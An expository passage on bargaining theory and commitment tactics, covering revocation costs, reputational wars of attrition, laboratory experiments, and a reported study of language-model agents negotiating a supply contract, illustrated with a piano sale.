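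*Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) shows that hidden contracts do not work as commitments when the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems between them. The game then has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with and without the contracts. Katz thought these conditions would typically fail. Terms written only to motivate the agent or share risk may then also commit the principal. Similarly, an operator that limits negotiating rounds to save computing might make its AI agent walk away from a slow buyer.

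Katz's result covers Nash equilibria, some of which rely on empty threats, so hidden delegation could still change the outcome in games where players move in turn. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, analysed a game like the one above, with gains of 5 and 1 dollars. They found one kind of equilibrium in which the responding player hires nobody and gets the low offer, and another in which she hires an agent who is firm at least four times in five and gets the high one. They consider the second more reasonable because a principal who wanted a flexible agent could have saved the hiring fee by playing herself, so the other side should infer from the hiring that the agent is firm.

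That inference is much weaker when the agent is a program. Software costs little and people use it to save time, so a buyer who meets an AI agent learns almost nothing about the agent's price limit. To reveal the limit, the agent's principal would have to show the buyer the agent's instructions.

It is not enough for the piano seller to show the buyer her agent's instructions if she can rewrite them during the talks. Bester and Sakovics (2001) study this problem in *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, while Koçkesen and Ok avoid it by assuming that the contract cannot change once play begins. Schelling had already seen it in contracts that bind a buyer through a third party. If the buyer has bet a third party 5,000 dollars that he won't pay more than 16,000, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. With an AI agent there may be no third party to persuade,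 and the piano seller can edit the price limit in a minute. Her instructions should therefore move the price only as far as the buyer trusts her not to change them.

### Nine models and a supply contract

Liang and Xu tested how language models bargain when each knows the other's discount factor. In their game, a seller makes a product for 30 dollars a unit and a buyer resells it for 60. They negotiate the quantity and the total payment. Demand averages either 80 units or 40. Only the buyer knows which, and the seller's instructions treat the two as equally likely. A deal at the best quantity creates about 2,160 dollars of surplus if demand is high and 960 if it is low. The sides alternate offers for at most ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

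Liang and Xu gave each agent the rules, the payoffs and both discount factors, and told it to maximise its profit after discounting. They did not tell it the best strategy. They compared the results with an equilibrium that other economists worked out for this game in 2015.

They used three models each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, ranging from older or smaller ones such as GPT-4o-mini to the companies' strongest at the time, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max. Of the 9,840 negotiations, 2,160 formed the core set, in which each model bargained against a copy of itself. Another 1,920 paired different models, and the rest used variations of the design.

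In the core set the agents agreed 98.9% of the time, but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. Their contracts captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before discounting for delay and 66.2% after, compared with 96.4% after discounting in equilibrium. The extra rounds took only seconds, so most of that loss came from the discount factors in the prompt. Liang and Xu therefore call the discounted figure a stress test. A principal would suffer the loss only if each round really reduced the deal's value to her as much as those factors imply, for instance because a manager had to approve every offer.

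The three strongest models took the longest, 3.25 rounds, and captured 98.9% of the surplus before discounting, while the three weakest took 2.75 rounds and captured 91.0%. One side accepted a loss in 19.2% of the weakest models' deals, although the prompt forbade it, compared with 0.6% of the middle group's deals and none of the strongest models' in these runs. Nearly all the loss-making deals came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models in the study without a reasoning mode.

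The announced discount factors moved the split in the direction the theory predicts, but by much less:

| Buyer's factor | Seller's factor | Buyer's share in equilibrium | Buyer's average share | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 70.9% | 2.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51% | 51.5% | 3.39 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25% | 51.3% | 3.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40.2% | 2.63 |

Like the students in Irvine, the agents stayed closer to an even split than the formula predicts. The oddest result is in the third row, where lowering the buyer's factor from 0.9 to 0.7 should have halved its share but hardly changed it. The agents seem to have recognised a large difference in patience without calculating how much a moderate one should affect the split.

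Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share, but that is only 13.8% of the total variation. Patience, model strength, the level of demand and who proposes first together explain 15.4%. The other 85% or so comes from factors outside the calculation, including which company made the model. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers averaged 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's, including 91.4% with Qwen3-Max.

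Pairing different models showed that these figures don't measure fixed strengths. Gemini-3-Pro split the surplus almost evenly with itself, but against the other two strongest models it took 66.7% as buyer and 47.9% as seller. Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% as seller. Switching which company's model was the seller changed the buyer's share by 7 to 18 percentage points. Within one company's range, the stronger model did better. GPT-5.2 got 52.3% when it bought from GPT-5-mini, which got 35.2% when the roles were reversed. Patience had a larger effect, even among the strongest models. Buyers averaged 80.6% of the surplus when the seller's factor was 0.4 and 46.1% when their own factor was 0.4.

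Limiting the agents to exchanging numbers, without messages, lowered the agreement rate to 96.4%. The overall split barely changed, but the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% with GPT-5-mini and fell from 51.4% to 45.9% with Gemini-3-Flash. Giving GPT-5.2 more computation for reasoning shortened its talks from 2.95 rounds to 2.53, without a statistically significant change in the split.

### Choosing the agent's patience

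Liang and Xu also tested whether a principal gains by giving her agent a discount factor different from her own. They gave one side's agent a factor of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 and kept the other side's at 0.9. They then valued each deal at the principal's true factor, either 0.9 or 0.7.

| Principal's true factor | Role | Setting that paid best on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Seller | 0.9 for all nine models |
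| 0.9 | Buyer | 0.9 for four models, a lower setting for five |
| 0.7 | Seller | 0.9 for seven models, 0.7 for two |
| 0.7 | Buyer | 0.7 for four models, 0.9 for three, 0.4 for two |

Liang and Xu advise sellers whose true discount factor is 0.9 to set their agent to match it. But 0.9 was the highest setting they tried, so those sellers could not overstate their patience. When the true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine seller models did better with an overstated factor. Both results fit bargaining theory, which predicts that a side gains by acting more patiently when the other side knows its setting.

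The buyers' results are harder to explain. With a true factor of 0.9, five of the nine models earned more by understating their patience. At a setting of 0.7, GPT-4o-mini earned 278 dollars more and GPT-5-mini 234 dollars more, on deals that created about 1,560 dollars on average. Part of the reason may be that, in the earlier table, a buyer at 0.7 got almost the same share as one at 0.9 and settled 0.3 rounds sooner. Liang and Xu attribute the gains to more frequent agreement, better terms or shorter talks, depending on the model. GPT-4o-mini is a poor guide, because when both sides were set to 0.9, one side accepted a loss in 54% of its deals.

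The average gain from choosing the best setting in each situation, compared with matching, was about 75 dollars for buyers and 18 for sellers at a true factor of 0.9, and 41 and 67 at 0.7. These figures are probably too high because they compare the best of three averages, each from 15 negotiations, with the matched one, so they can't fall below zero and some of the gain will be luck. However, a statistical test that shuffled the settings at random rejected the hypothesis that they made no difference. Liang and Xu did not study what happens when both principals choose their settings strategically.

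Liang and Xu ran another 540 negotiations with every mention of discounting and patience removed from the prompts. Compared with the runs in which both sides had a discount factor of 0.9, the talks lengthened from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds, and the share of deals struck in the first round fell from 8.5% to 4.3%. The surplus captured before discounting hardly changed, at 94.9% against 95.2%. The buyer's share rose from 51.5% to 54.1%, a difference that chance could explain, and buyers still did best with Alibaba's models and worst with OpenAI's. Liang and Xu conclude that the discount factor in the prompt mainly sets the pace of the talks. That holds when the factors are equal and give neither side an advantage, but in the runs with unequal factors they also affected how the surplus was divided.

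Liang and Xu caution that the shares they report depend on the wording of the prompts, which differed for buyers and sellers, and that specific figures and rankings will need to be measured again as companies update their models. They tested no models from Anthropic, Meta or xAI. They also left out the approval steps and price checks that surround commercial agents, so no person could intervene.

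For a principal, the experiment's most important limit is that each agent knew the other's discount factor and had no reason to doubt it. The experiment therefore corresponds to an open mandate with no chance of an override. Liang and Xu did not test what happens when the other side can't see an agent's patience, which will usually be the case when a seller sends an agent to haggle over a piano.

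## Binding oneself and the cost of backing down

A bargainer can gain by losing the freedom to concede, which Schelling called a paradox. Tactics like the firm mandate rely on this, and that mandate earned the piano seller 60 dollars when the buyer could read it. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling later recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book instead of the book.

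A commitment is a step that a bargainer takes before the other side decides, and that removes her later choices or makes them more expensive. The words "I won't take less than 480" can also express something else:

- A threat announces a harmful response to a refusal. If the seller says that she will smash the piano unless she gets 480 dollars, she has no reason to do it once the buyer has refused, and he knows that. To make him believe her, she would have to commit herself to smashing it.
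- A stubborn preference means that she would truly rather keep the piano than sell it for 470. She gives up nothing by refusing, but she also gains little by selling at 480. Schelling remarks that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a man who really is.
- Patience lowers the cost of waiting for a better offer. A patient seller will still take 450 if she expects nothing better.

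Few commitments are absolute. A union leader who has promised his members $2 an hour can still sign for $1.60, but he may lose his job for it. A party's revocation cost is what it loses by backing down from a declared demand. In his non-technical introduction, Muthoo imagines a territorial dispute between a minority government in a strong democracy and an unelected government. The democratic government would lose a lot by retreating publicly and the unelected one almost nothing, so the democratic government can expect better terms.

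### Paying to retreat

The formal model comes from *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo 1996). Both sides simultaneously announce how much of the surplus they want. If the demands add up to more than the surplus, the parties settle by the Nash bargaining solution, but each bears a cost that grows with the gap between its demand and the share it accepts.

In the simplest case, the seller loses k₁ dollars for every dollar she retreats from her demand, and the buyer loses k₂. Let the surplus be 1 and the demands z₁ and z₂.

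1. Giving up one more dollar costs the seller 1 + k₁ dollars, which is the dollar itself plus the revocation cost. It costs the buyer 1 + k₂.
2. Under Nash's rule, the party that would lose the smaller percentage of its gain gives way. When the two demands exactly use up the surplus, those percentages are in the ratio of (1 + k₁)/z₁ to (1 + k₂)/z₂.
3. If the seller's figure is higher, she can raise her demand a little and the buyer will give way. If his is higher, he can do the same to her. Neither can gain only when the figures are equal, so z₁/z₂ = (1 + k₁)/(1 + k₂).
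4. Since z₁ + z₂ = 1, the seller's share is

z₁ = (1 + k₁) / (2 + k₁ + k₂)

Raising k₁ adds the same amount to the top and bottom of a fraction smaller than 1, so her share rises. Raising k₂ adds only to the bottom, so her share falls. This agrees with Muthoo's general theorem that a player's share strictly increases with her own marginal cost of revoking.

If backing down costs the seller 3 dollars for each dollar she concedes and costs the buyer 1, she gets 4/6 of the 100-dollar surplus, or 66.67 dollars. Neither side pays a cost for backing down, because their demands add up to exactly the surplus. She would do worse by demanding more. If she had demanded 90 dollars against his 33.33, they would have settled at 75.42 for her, but backing down by 14.58 would have cost her 43.75 and left her with 31.67.

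Nash's rule assumes that the parties can keep talking after their demands clash. *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) replaces it with a single simultaneous choice, in which each side either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. This produces a range of possible splits, which narrows as the costs of backing down rise.

| Seller's loss per dollar of retreat | Buyer's loss per dollar of retreat | Seller's gain, Muthoo | Seller's possible gains, Dutta |
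|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 33.33 | 20.00 to 40.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 50.00 | 33.33 to 66.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 66.67 | 60.00 to 80.00 |
| 9 | 1 | 83.33 | 81.82 to 90.91 |
| 90 | 10 | 89.22 | 89.11 to 90.10 |

The upper limits show how an excessive demand strengthens the other side. In the third row, suppose the seller demands 90 dollars, leaving 10 for the buyer, and the buyer demands 21. If he accepted her offer, he would get 10 dollars but pay 11 for backing down, so he prefers no deal. If she accepted his, she would get 79 dollars and pay 33 for backing down, leaving her 46 ahead. She therefore concedes, because her own offer left him too little to make conceding worthwhile.

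### When both sides bind themselves

In these two models each side knows what a retreat would cost the other, so their demands never clash. Schelling described how a clash could arise when two people bargain by letter. Each writer is bound once he signs his letter, but the other learns of the demand only when the letter arrives. Both may sign incompatible demands before either letter is delivered, and then there is no sale.

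Vincent Crawford (1982) moved the uncertainty to the cost of backing down. In his model, as Dutta describes it, this cost does not depend on how far a party retreats, and each side learns its own cost only after making its demand. Suppose both sides have demanded 70 of the 100 dollars, and each side's cost is independently 10 or 40 dollars, with equal chances. Giving in brings 30 dollars, so a party with a cost of 40 won't do it. In one case out of four both costs are 40, and the surplus is lost. Dutta's *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* shows that such disagreement disappears in equilibrium if both sides face the same uncertain cost and learn it before they choose whether to stick to their demands. Those conditions might fit two agents under one marketplace's penalty rules, but not a program bargaining with a person whose pride makes backing down costly.

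Making commitment easier can leave both sides worse off. Suppose each party can try to bind itself to demanding 90 dollars of a 100-dollar surplus, and an attempt works half the time. If only one side succeeds, the other accepts 10 dollars. If neither does, they split the surplus evenly, and if both do, there is no deal.

| Cost of an attempt | Who attempts it | Average gain after costs |
|---|---|---|
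| 25 dollars | Neither | 50 each |
| 10 dollars | One side | 60 for that side, 30 for the other |
| 1 dollar | Both | 36.50 each |

When an attempt to bind itself costs 1 dollar, each side does better by trying, regardless of what the other does. Trying adds 20 dollars to its average gain if the other side doesn't try and 7.50 dollars if it does. But when both try, a quarter of the deals fail, and both sides end up worse off than when the device was too expensive to be worth using.

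A more reliable device would be less dangerous in this example. If attempts to commit worked more than 80% of the time, a party that expected the other to try would do better to hold back and take the 10 dollars. Miettinen and Vanberg, in *Commitment and conflict in multilateral bargaining*, similarly find that when several parties must all agree, efficient equilibria disappear exactly when commitments are likely enough to fail.

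In a 2008 model by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen, the parties choose how much to claim, and in the only equilibrium both try to commit to the whole surplus. More reliable commitments don't prevent this, because a party that holds back gets nothing if the other succeeds. If attempts work 90% of the time, both succeed and deadlock in 81% of cases, and each side averages 9.50 dollars. A party that held back would average only 5 dollars. In his 2022 survey of this literature, *Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, Miettinen names as the key finding that costly commitments with uncertain success may make waste unavoidable, even when both sides know everything else about each other.

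Longer talks reduce the loss but don't eliminate it. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta (2024) models talks with no last round and finds that the parties either agree at once or make incompatible demands, wait, and then make costly concessions.

### An experiment with binding minimums

In most of these models both sides can commit equally well, but when offers alternate, the chance to commit can favour the responder. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2009) adds low-cost commitments to a finite-round version of Rubinstein's game. As the costs shrink and the number of rounds grows, the two players' shares swap. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the opener gets 47.40 of 100 dollars instead of 52.60, because the responder can bind itself to refuse a low offer before the opener makes one.

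Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested this advantage in single-round bargaining among 288 students in Jena, Germany. In each pair, one student proposed a division of 12 euros and the other accepted or refused it. A refusal left the proposer with 2 euros and the responder with nothing, so a deal created 10 euros of surplus. Each student played the game 16 times, always in the same role and against a new opponent.

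In the basic game, the responder set a minimum acceptable offer that the proposer couldn't see. In another version, the responder chose a binding minimum that the proposer saw before making an offer. In a third, both players chose binding minimums at the same time and then saw each other's. Neither player could revoke a commitment within the round.

If players care only about money, the proposer takes everything in the basic game. In the other two games, the responder should commit to a minimum of 10 euros and receive it. The proposer gains nothing by committing, because he can wait to see the responder's minimum and offer exactly that.

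| Who could commit | Predicted payoffs, proposer and responder | Estimated payoffs at the end, proposer and responder |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12 and 0 | 5.91 and 3.63 |
| Responder | 2 and 10 | 5.73 and 5.94 |
| Both | 2 and 10 | 6.12 and 6.05 |

(The estimates come from separate regressions for each role, which is why the last pair adds up to slightly more than 12.)

The power to commit was worth about 2.30 euros to responders by the end, but they did not use it as the theory predicts. Most committed to about half, and none committed to 10 euros, whereas proposers in the basic game tried 39 times to keep 10 or more. When both sides could commit, nearly everyone settled on 5 or 6 euros. Chlaß and Miettinen conclude that responders earned more than proposers when only responders could commit, but their payoff analysis shows no significant difference between the two.

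Binding minimums also made agreement more likely. By the last rounds, the agreement rate was 21 percentage points higher than in the basic game when only responders could commit, and 26 points higher when both sides could. Almost every pair then reached a deal. Ellingsen and Miettinen's model predicts the opposite, that commitments will clash, but the conditions here were much more favorable to agreement. Commitments always worked, both sides saw them before the offer, and everyone knew that half of the money was 6 euros. Agreement still took practice, and its rate rose by one or two points with each round.

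Chlaß and Miettinen think participants made modest demands because they cared about reciprocity and equal opportunities. Whether an AI agent would hold back in the same way depends on its training and instructions. An agent told to maximise profit might well commit to demanding 10 euros, and the experiment doesn't show how often people would accept the remaining 2 euros.

Chlaß and Miettinen also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which responders chose both the minimum they committed to and the cost of backing down from it. Proposers conceded more when that cost was high enough to make backing down pointless, but responders often set it too low to bind themselves. Telling responders about the proposer's commitment did not change their own, so the risk of conflicting commitments does not seem to have deterred them.

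### What could bind a program

An AI agent's commitment can move the price only if the counterpart sees it, believes it will hold, and can still act on it. Schelling calls a commitment a needless surrender of flexibility if the other side can't see and understand it. The third condition fails if the counterpart has already made an incompatible commitment, has no time left to accept, or would gain nothing by accepting the demand.

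The seller could publish her agent's code, including a rule that rejects any price below 480 dollars. The buyer's own agent can read the rule in a second, although a man browsing for pianos probably never will. But the published file doesn't show the buyer which program is answering him. To verify that, he would need a marketplace that runs the published code itself, or a chip that signs a statement of what it is running. The rule must also be ordinary code, because if the seller publishes only the instructions she gave a language model, the buyer can't be sure how the model will respond to a clever argument. If these conditions hold, the buyer can act on the rule as long as he reads it before he commits himself.

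A limit that only a person can lift is easier to see. The marketplace can tell the buyer that any price below 480 needs the seller's approval. But if she can approve it from her phone in ten seconds, he will offer 450 and expect her to accept, so the approval has to be slow. Schelling mentions the time lock on a bank vault, which protects the manager because he can't open it on demand. If changing the limit takes three days and the talks end tomorrow, the seller can't approve a lower price in time, but the buyer can still accept 480 until the talks end.

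A contract with a penalty binds only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking the contract. Suppose the seller deposits 30 dollars with a service that gives the money to charity if she sells below 480. If the buyer makes a last offer of 431, she accepts, because she gains 31 dollars from the sale and loses only 30. She would refuse every offer below 480 only if the deposit were at least 80 dollars, her whole gain at that price. The buyer can check the contract and the deposit, so he has good reason to believe them, unless the collector of the penalty might waive it for a fee, as in Schelling's example of the bet. Schelling's remedies were to bet with so many people that buying them all out would cost too much, or to use an institution whose business depends on its reputation for never renegotiating. A program that holds the deposit and pays it out automatically might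 serve the same purpose, provided nobody can alter it.

The seller could also be out of reach, such as on a long flight. Schelling thought that a party known to be unable to receive messages has an advantage, since no message can deter her. But her absence is hard to prove, and a buyer who doubts it can wait for her to land. Her absence also works as a commitment only if her agent has a fixed limit, because an agent with discretion can concede without her. If the agent's limit is fixed and the buyer has bound himself to 420, the sale fails because neither side can concede.

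A limit on price alone also leaves other ways to retreat. The buyer can offer 480 dollars if the seller adds delivery and two tunings, which cost the seller 40. Schelling saw that extra terms like these weaken a commitment by giving the committed party a way out. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover the value of the whole deal, which is much harder to write in code than a price limit.

A more general objection is that software can't commit at all, because anyone who can write a prompt can write another one. An agent's revocation cost would then be close to zero, which would put it at a disadvantage against many people. For example, a buyer who has told his wife that he won't pay more than a certain price may lose a dollar's worth of pride for every dollar he concedes. With k₁ = 0 for the agent and k₂ = 1 for the buyer, the linear formula gives the seller's side 33.33 dollars, so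 the buyer gains 16.67 dollars from his potential embarrassment.

The objection is right about a limit that exists only in the prompt. The counterpart may also try to argue the agent out of such a limit. Schelling noted that a bargainer can undo an opponent's commitment by convincing him that it doesn't apply to the case at hand, and a language model that joins such an argument may lose it. But one program can have the power to make offers and another the power to sign a sale. If the marketplace's payment system rejects any price below 480 until Monday, a new prompt changes only what the agent writes. The seller's revocation cost is then whatever it would take to make the marketplace break its own rule, and a marketplace that did so for her would find it hard to sell that protection to others.

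An effective lock also brings back the danger that the two sides commit to incompatible prices. If the seller locks her side at 480 or more while the buyer locks his at 420 or less, the sale fails even though both would have gained from it. A marketplace could prevent this by showing each lock to the other side before that side can set its own. The advantage would then go to whoever sets a lock first, and an agent could do that within a second of the listing.

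## Reputation for refusing to concede

A seller who is not bound to her price can still act as though she were. If the buyer thinks she may be someone who will never sell for less than 470 dollars, he takes each refusal as further evidence that she is, and he may give in before he finds out. Unlike a seller who is bound, she can lower her price whenever she likes.

The bluff works only if some sellers really are immovable. An obstinate type is a bargainer who demands a fixed share, accepts that share or more, and always refuses less. Some people seem to behave this way. *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* (Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen, 2022) cites experiments in which one player makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Even in late rounds, some players keep demanding more than 80% of the money, although responders refuse so often that a smaller demand would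 earn more. A program with a price floor that its owner never revisits fits the definition exactly.

An ordinary bargainer would rather take 30 dollars than wait forever for 70, but can gain by pretending to be obstinate. If no ordinary seller ever did this, buyers would know that any seller demanding 70 dollars was obstinate. An ordinary buyer would then accept the remaining 30 dollars at once, so every ordinary seller would want to demand 70 dollars too.

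### Two demands that don't fit

The standard model comes from *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000). Suppose an agent selling the piano demands 70 of the 100 dollars of surplus, and the buyer also demands 70. Neither can tell whether the other is obstinate. From then on, each side either holds out or accepts the 30 dollars that the other's demand leaves.

Nobody proposes 50 because doing so would reveal that they are not obstinate, while the other party still might be. Abreu and Gul prove that if the parties can make offers frequently, the one who has revealed this must then settle almost at once on roughly the other's terms. Proposing a compromise therefore amounts to giving in, so the parties end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to give in first.

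The surplus is 1. Party 1 demands a₁, has discount rate r₁ and is obstinate with probability z₁. For party 2, these are a₂, r₂ and z₂.

1. If party 2 gives in now, it gets 1 − a₁. Putting this off costs it r₂(1 − a₁) per unit of time.
2. If party 1 gives in instead, party 2 gets a₂, which is better by a₁ + a₂ − 1.
3. Party 2 is willing either to wait or to give in only if the chance that party 1 gives in, multiplied by that gain, equals the cost of waiting. Party 1 must therefore concede at the rate λ₁ = r₂(1 − a₁) / (a₁ + a₂ − 1). By the same reasoning, λ₂ = r₁(1 − a₂) / (a₁ + a₂ − 1).
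4. Only ordinary parties concede, so the longer party 1 holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate. That probability grows at the rate λ₁ and reaches 1 after a time of −ln z₁ / λ₁.
5. Both probabilities must reach 1 at the same moment. If party 1's got there earlier, an ordinary party 2 would give in at that point, and party 1 would stop conceding just beforehand to collect the gain. That would break the balance in step 3.
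6. The party whose reputation would take longer to build must therefore give in at the very start with some probability, so that holding out gives its reputation a head start. If that is party 2, the probability is 1 − z₂ × z₁^(−λ₂/λ₁).

### A patient agent and a hurried buyer

Suppose each side is obstinate with probability 0.05, and each week of waiting the seller loses 2% of the value and the buyer loses 10%.

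A week's delay costs the buyer 10% of 30 dollars, or 3 dollars. If the agent gives in, he gains 40, so the agent must concede at a rate of 3/40, or 7.5% a week. A week costs the seller's side only 60 cents, so the buyer needs to concede at only 1.5% a week. The agent's reputation would be complete after 40 weeks and the buyer's after 200. The buyer must therefore give in at the start with probability

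1 − 0.05 × 0.05^(−0.015/0.075) = 1 − 0.05^0.8 = 0.909

This figure covers all buyers, including the obstinate ones who never give in. Levin's lecture notes on the model, *Bargaining and Reputation* (2006), point out that the probability is higher for an ordinary party. Here it is 95.7%.

| Time | Probability that the agent is obstinate | Probability that the buyer is obstinate | Chance that talks are still going on |
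|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demands | 5% | 5% | |
| Just after the start | 5% | 55% | 9.1% |
| 10 weeks | 11% | 64% | 3.7% |
| 20 weeks | 22% | 74% | 1.5% |
| 30 weeks | 47% | 86% | 0.6% |
| 40 weeks | 100% | 100% | 0.25% |

After 40 weeks only two obstinate parties can still be talking, and they never agree.

An ordinary seller using this agent gets 66.40 dollars on average, and an ordinary buyer gets 30. Patience helps the seller indirectly. The buyer loses a lot by waiting, so he holds out only if the agent is fairly likely to give in soon. Each week in which it doesn't is therefore strong evidence that it never will. The buyer's persistence is much weaker evidence that he will never concede, because the seller's side loses so little by waiting that the agent would hold out even against a buyer who rarely conceded. The two discount rates affect the 0.909 only through their ratio, so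 halving both would leave it unchanged and double the 40 weeks.

The outcome also depends on how likely each side is to be obstinate in the other's eyes. In the following cases both still demand 70 dollars:

| Agent obstinate | Buyer obstinate | Weekly loss, seller and buyer | Who gives in at the start, and how often | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 2% and 10% | Buyer, 90.9% | 66.40 dollars |
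| 5% | 5% | Equal | Neither | 30.00 dollars |
| 30% | 5% | Equal | Buyer, 83.3% | 63.30 dollars |
| 0.1% | 5% | Equal | Agent, 98.0% | 30.00 dollars |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% and 10% | Buyer, 80.1% | 62.00 dollars |

In the second row, two equally patient ordinary parties expect 30 dollars each, and the other 40 is lost to delay. If each loses 2% a week, half of such talks last longer than 23 weeks.

The third row might describe a person who believes that selling programs often have rigid limits and knows that people rarely do. The fourth describes an agent with a reputation for being agreeable. In the extreme case, where one side is certainly ordinary and the other might be obstinate, the ordinary side gives in at once. Roger Myerson had shown this in 1991, finding that when both sides are patient, the possibly obstinate side gets close to its full demand, regardless of which side loses more from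 delay.

### Why greed weakens the pose

A party that asks for more leaves the other side less to lose by waiting. The other side is then content to wait even if it sees little chance of a concession, so the greedy party's reputation grows slowly. Suppose the buyer still demands 70 dollars and thinks the agent is obstinate with probability 0.05 whatever it demands:

| Agent's demand | Who gives in at the start, and how often | Seller's average gain |
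|---|---|---|
| 70 dollars | Buyer, 90.9% | 66.40 dollars |
| 85 dollars | Buyer, 83.4% | 75.90 dollars |
| 90 dollars | Buyer, 69.8% | 71.90 dollars |
| 95 dollars | Agent, 39.3% | 30.00 dollars |

If the agent demands 70 dollars, an ordinary buyer can't expect more than 30, whatever he asks for. If the agent demands 85, the buyer can ask for between 15 and 25 dollars. His reputation then grows faster than the agent's, and he can expect slightly more than the 15 dollars he would get by giving in. In a 1999 model by Shinsuke Kambe, the parties can open with any demand and may then become truly attached to it. Fanning and Wolitzky report in *Reputational Bargaining*, their 2020 survey of this literature, that the parties in Kambe's model choose demands that add up to exactly the surplus and leave neither reputation ahead. With the figures above, the agent asks for 83.33 dollars, the buyer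 asks for 16.67, and they agree at once.

The alternating-offers game also predicts this division from discount rates alone when offers come quickly, 0.10/(0.02 + 0.10). Abreu and Gul's model approaches the same split as obstinate types become rare on both sides at the same pace, provided that every demand has an obstinate type close to it. If the agent asks for 83.33 dollars, its reputation grows faster than that of any buyer who asks for more than 16.67. When both reputations start near zero, they take so long to build that the agent's faster growth makes the buyer almost certain to give in at the start.

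The two theories differ on whether speed helps. In the alternating-offers game, an agent that countered in one second took 98.36 dollars from an equally patient buyer who needed a minute. Abreu and Gul find that if each side has some small chance of being obstinate and both can make offers frequently, the agent's quick replies earn it nothing extra once the opening demands are on the table. They note that the timing of offers can matter again if an obstinate party demands 70 dollars but would secretly take 56.

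Other assumptions matter more. In a 2018 variant that Fanning and Wolitzky cite, obstinate parties choose their own demands, so a demand may reveal something, and almost any division can be an equilibrium. They also describe Alexander Wolitzky's 2012 study of what a party can guarantee itself if it knows only that the other side is rational, without assuming that the two sides' expectations match. If the party becomes bound to what it announces with probability z, it can guarantee a share of 1/(1 − ln z). At 5% that is 25 dollars, well short of 83. To secure it, the party announces a demand for 25 dollars that rises each week by enough to make up for the delay, which would be easy to program.

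### When the other side can leave

In all these examples, the only alternative to giving in is to wait. *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties* (Compte and Jehiel, 2002) also lets the parties leave. Suppose the seller and the buyer are equally patient, obstinate parties demand 70 dollars, and each side has an outside option worth 33. A buyer convinced that the seller is obstinate would leave with 33 instead of accepting the remaining 30. An ordinary seller who imitates an obstinate one can therefore never collect the 70, so she does better to stop imitating at once. The same is true of an ordinary buyer, so two ordinary parties agree immediately on a nearly even split. If neither party could be obstinate, the outside options would have no effect, since both sides would expect about 50 anyway. Compte and Jehiel reach a similar conclusion when the outside options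 may arrive only later or when only one side has one.

Fanning and Wolitzky doubt that the buyer's outside option removes the seller's incentive to pose as obstinate in general. A seller who demands 60 leaves the buyer 40, which is more than his outside option of 33, so posing can still work if some obstinate sellers demand 60. The outside option limits how much a poser can demand, and it removes the incentive completely only when every obstinate type demands more than that limit.

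*Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026) extends the analysis to a buyer whose valuation and outside option are both private. The Coase conjecture holds that a seller who can't commit to a price ends up charging about what the least eager buyer would pay. When there are many possible obstinate types, each very unlikely, the seller sets a price below the larger of the lowest outside option and half the lowest valuation. The buyer accepts at once or leaves, so there is no war of attrition.

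### Posing in the laboratory

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested Abreu and Gul's model in *Bargaining and reputation*. Two players each stated a demand, and if the demands clashed, either player could hold out or accept the other's at any moment. Some players faced a computer that never conceded, but nobody knew whether their opponent was a computer or a person. As Fanning and Wolitzky summarise the results, these players made the computer's demand more often than a control group who always faced people, which suggests that they saw the benefit of being mistaken for a computer. Many still asked for an equal split, and agreements took longer than the theory predicts. Some players conceded from the start, with opening demands low enough to satisfy the obstinate ones.

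Heggedal and colleagues added outside options and let players change their offers. The players took turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrank by 10% after each round. In some versions they might face a robot that always demanded 70%, and in some they could leave with a third of the sum. An ordinary player who goes first should ask for 53%. Players should imitate the robot when there is no outside option, but not when there is one, because an opponent would rather leave with a third than accept the 30% that a robot offers.

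When players knew that robots were present, the outside option sharply reduced both imitation and delay, as predicted. Without robots, it reduced delay but left imitation unchanged. In those games, players had no common idea of what an obstinate opponent would demand, although a substantial share of them behaved obstinately themselves. In another version, telling players after each game whether they had faced a robot or a person had little further effect.

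The outside option didn't make the players better off overall, because they used it too often. Some preferred to leave with less money rather than accept an unequal offer, which Heggedal and colleagues attribute mainly to a dislike of unfairness. Aggressive demands remained common even in later games. An agent that pretends it won't concede has to account for people who reject unequal offers. Suppose it demands 70 dollars and gets 33 from its outside option if the buyer walks away. If buyers always accepted an even split of 50 dollars each, the demand would earn more on average only if more than 46% of them accepted it.

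### Many buyers in a row

A dealer with a thousand pianos can risk losing a sale to build a reputation that helps in later sales, which a seller with only one piano cannot do. Fanning and Wolitzky point to a 1989 result by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, in which a patient party faces a succession of opponents who each play once. If there is some chance that the patient party is a type that always sticks to its best commitment, it earns about as much as if it really were committed.

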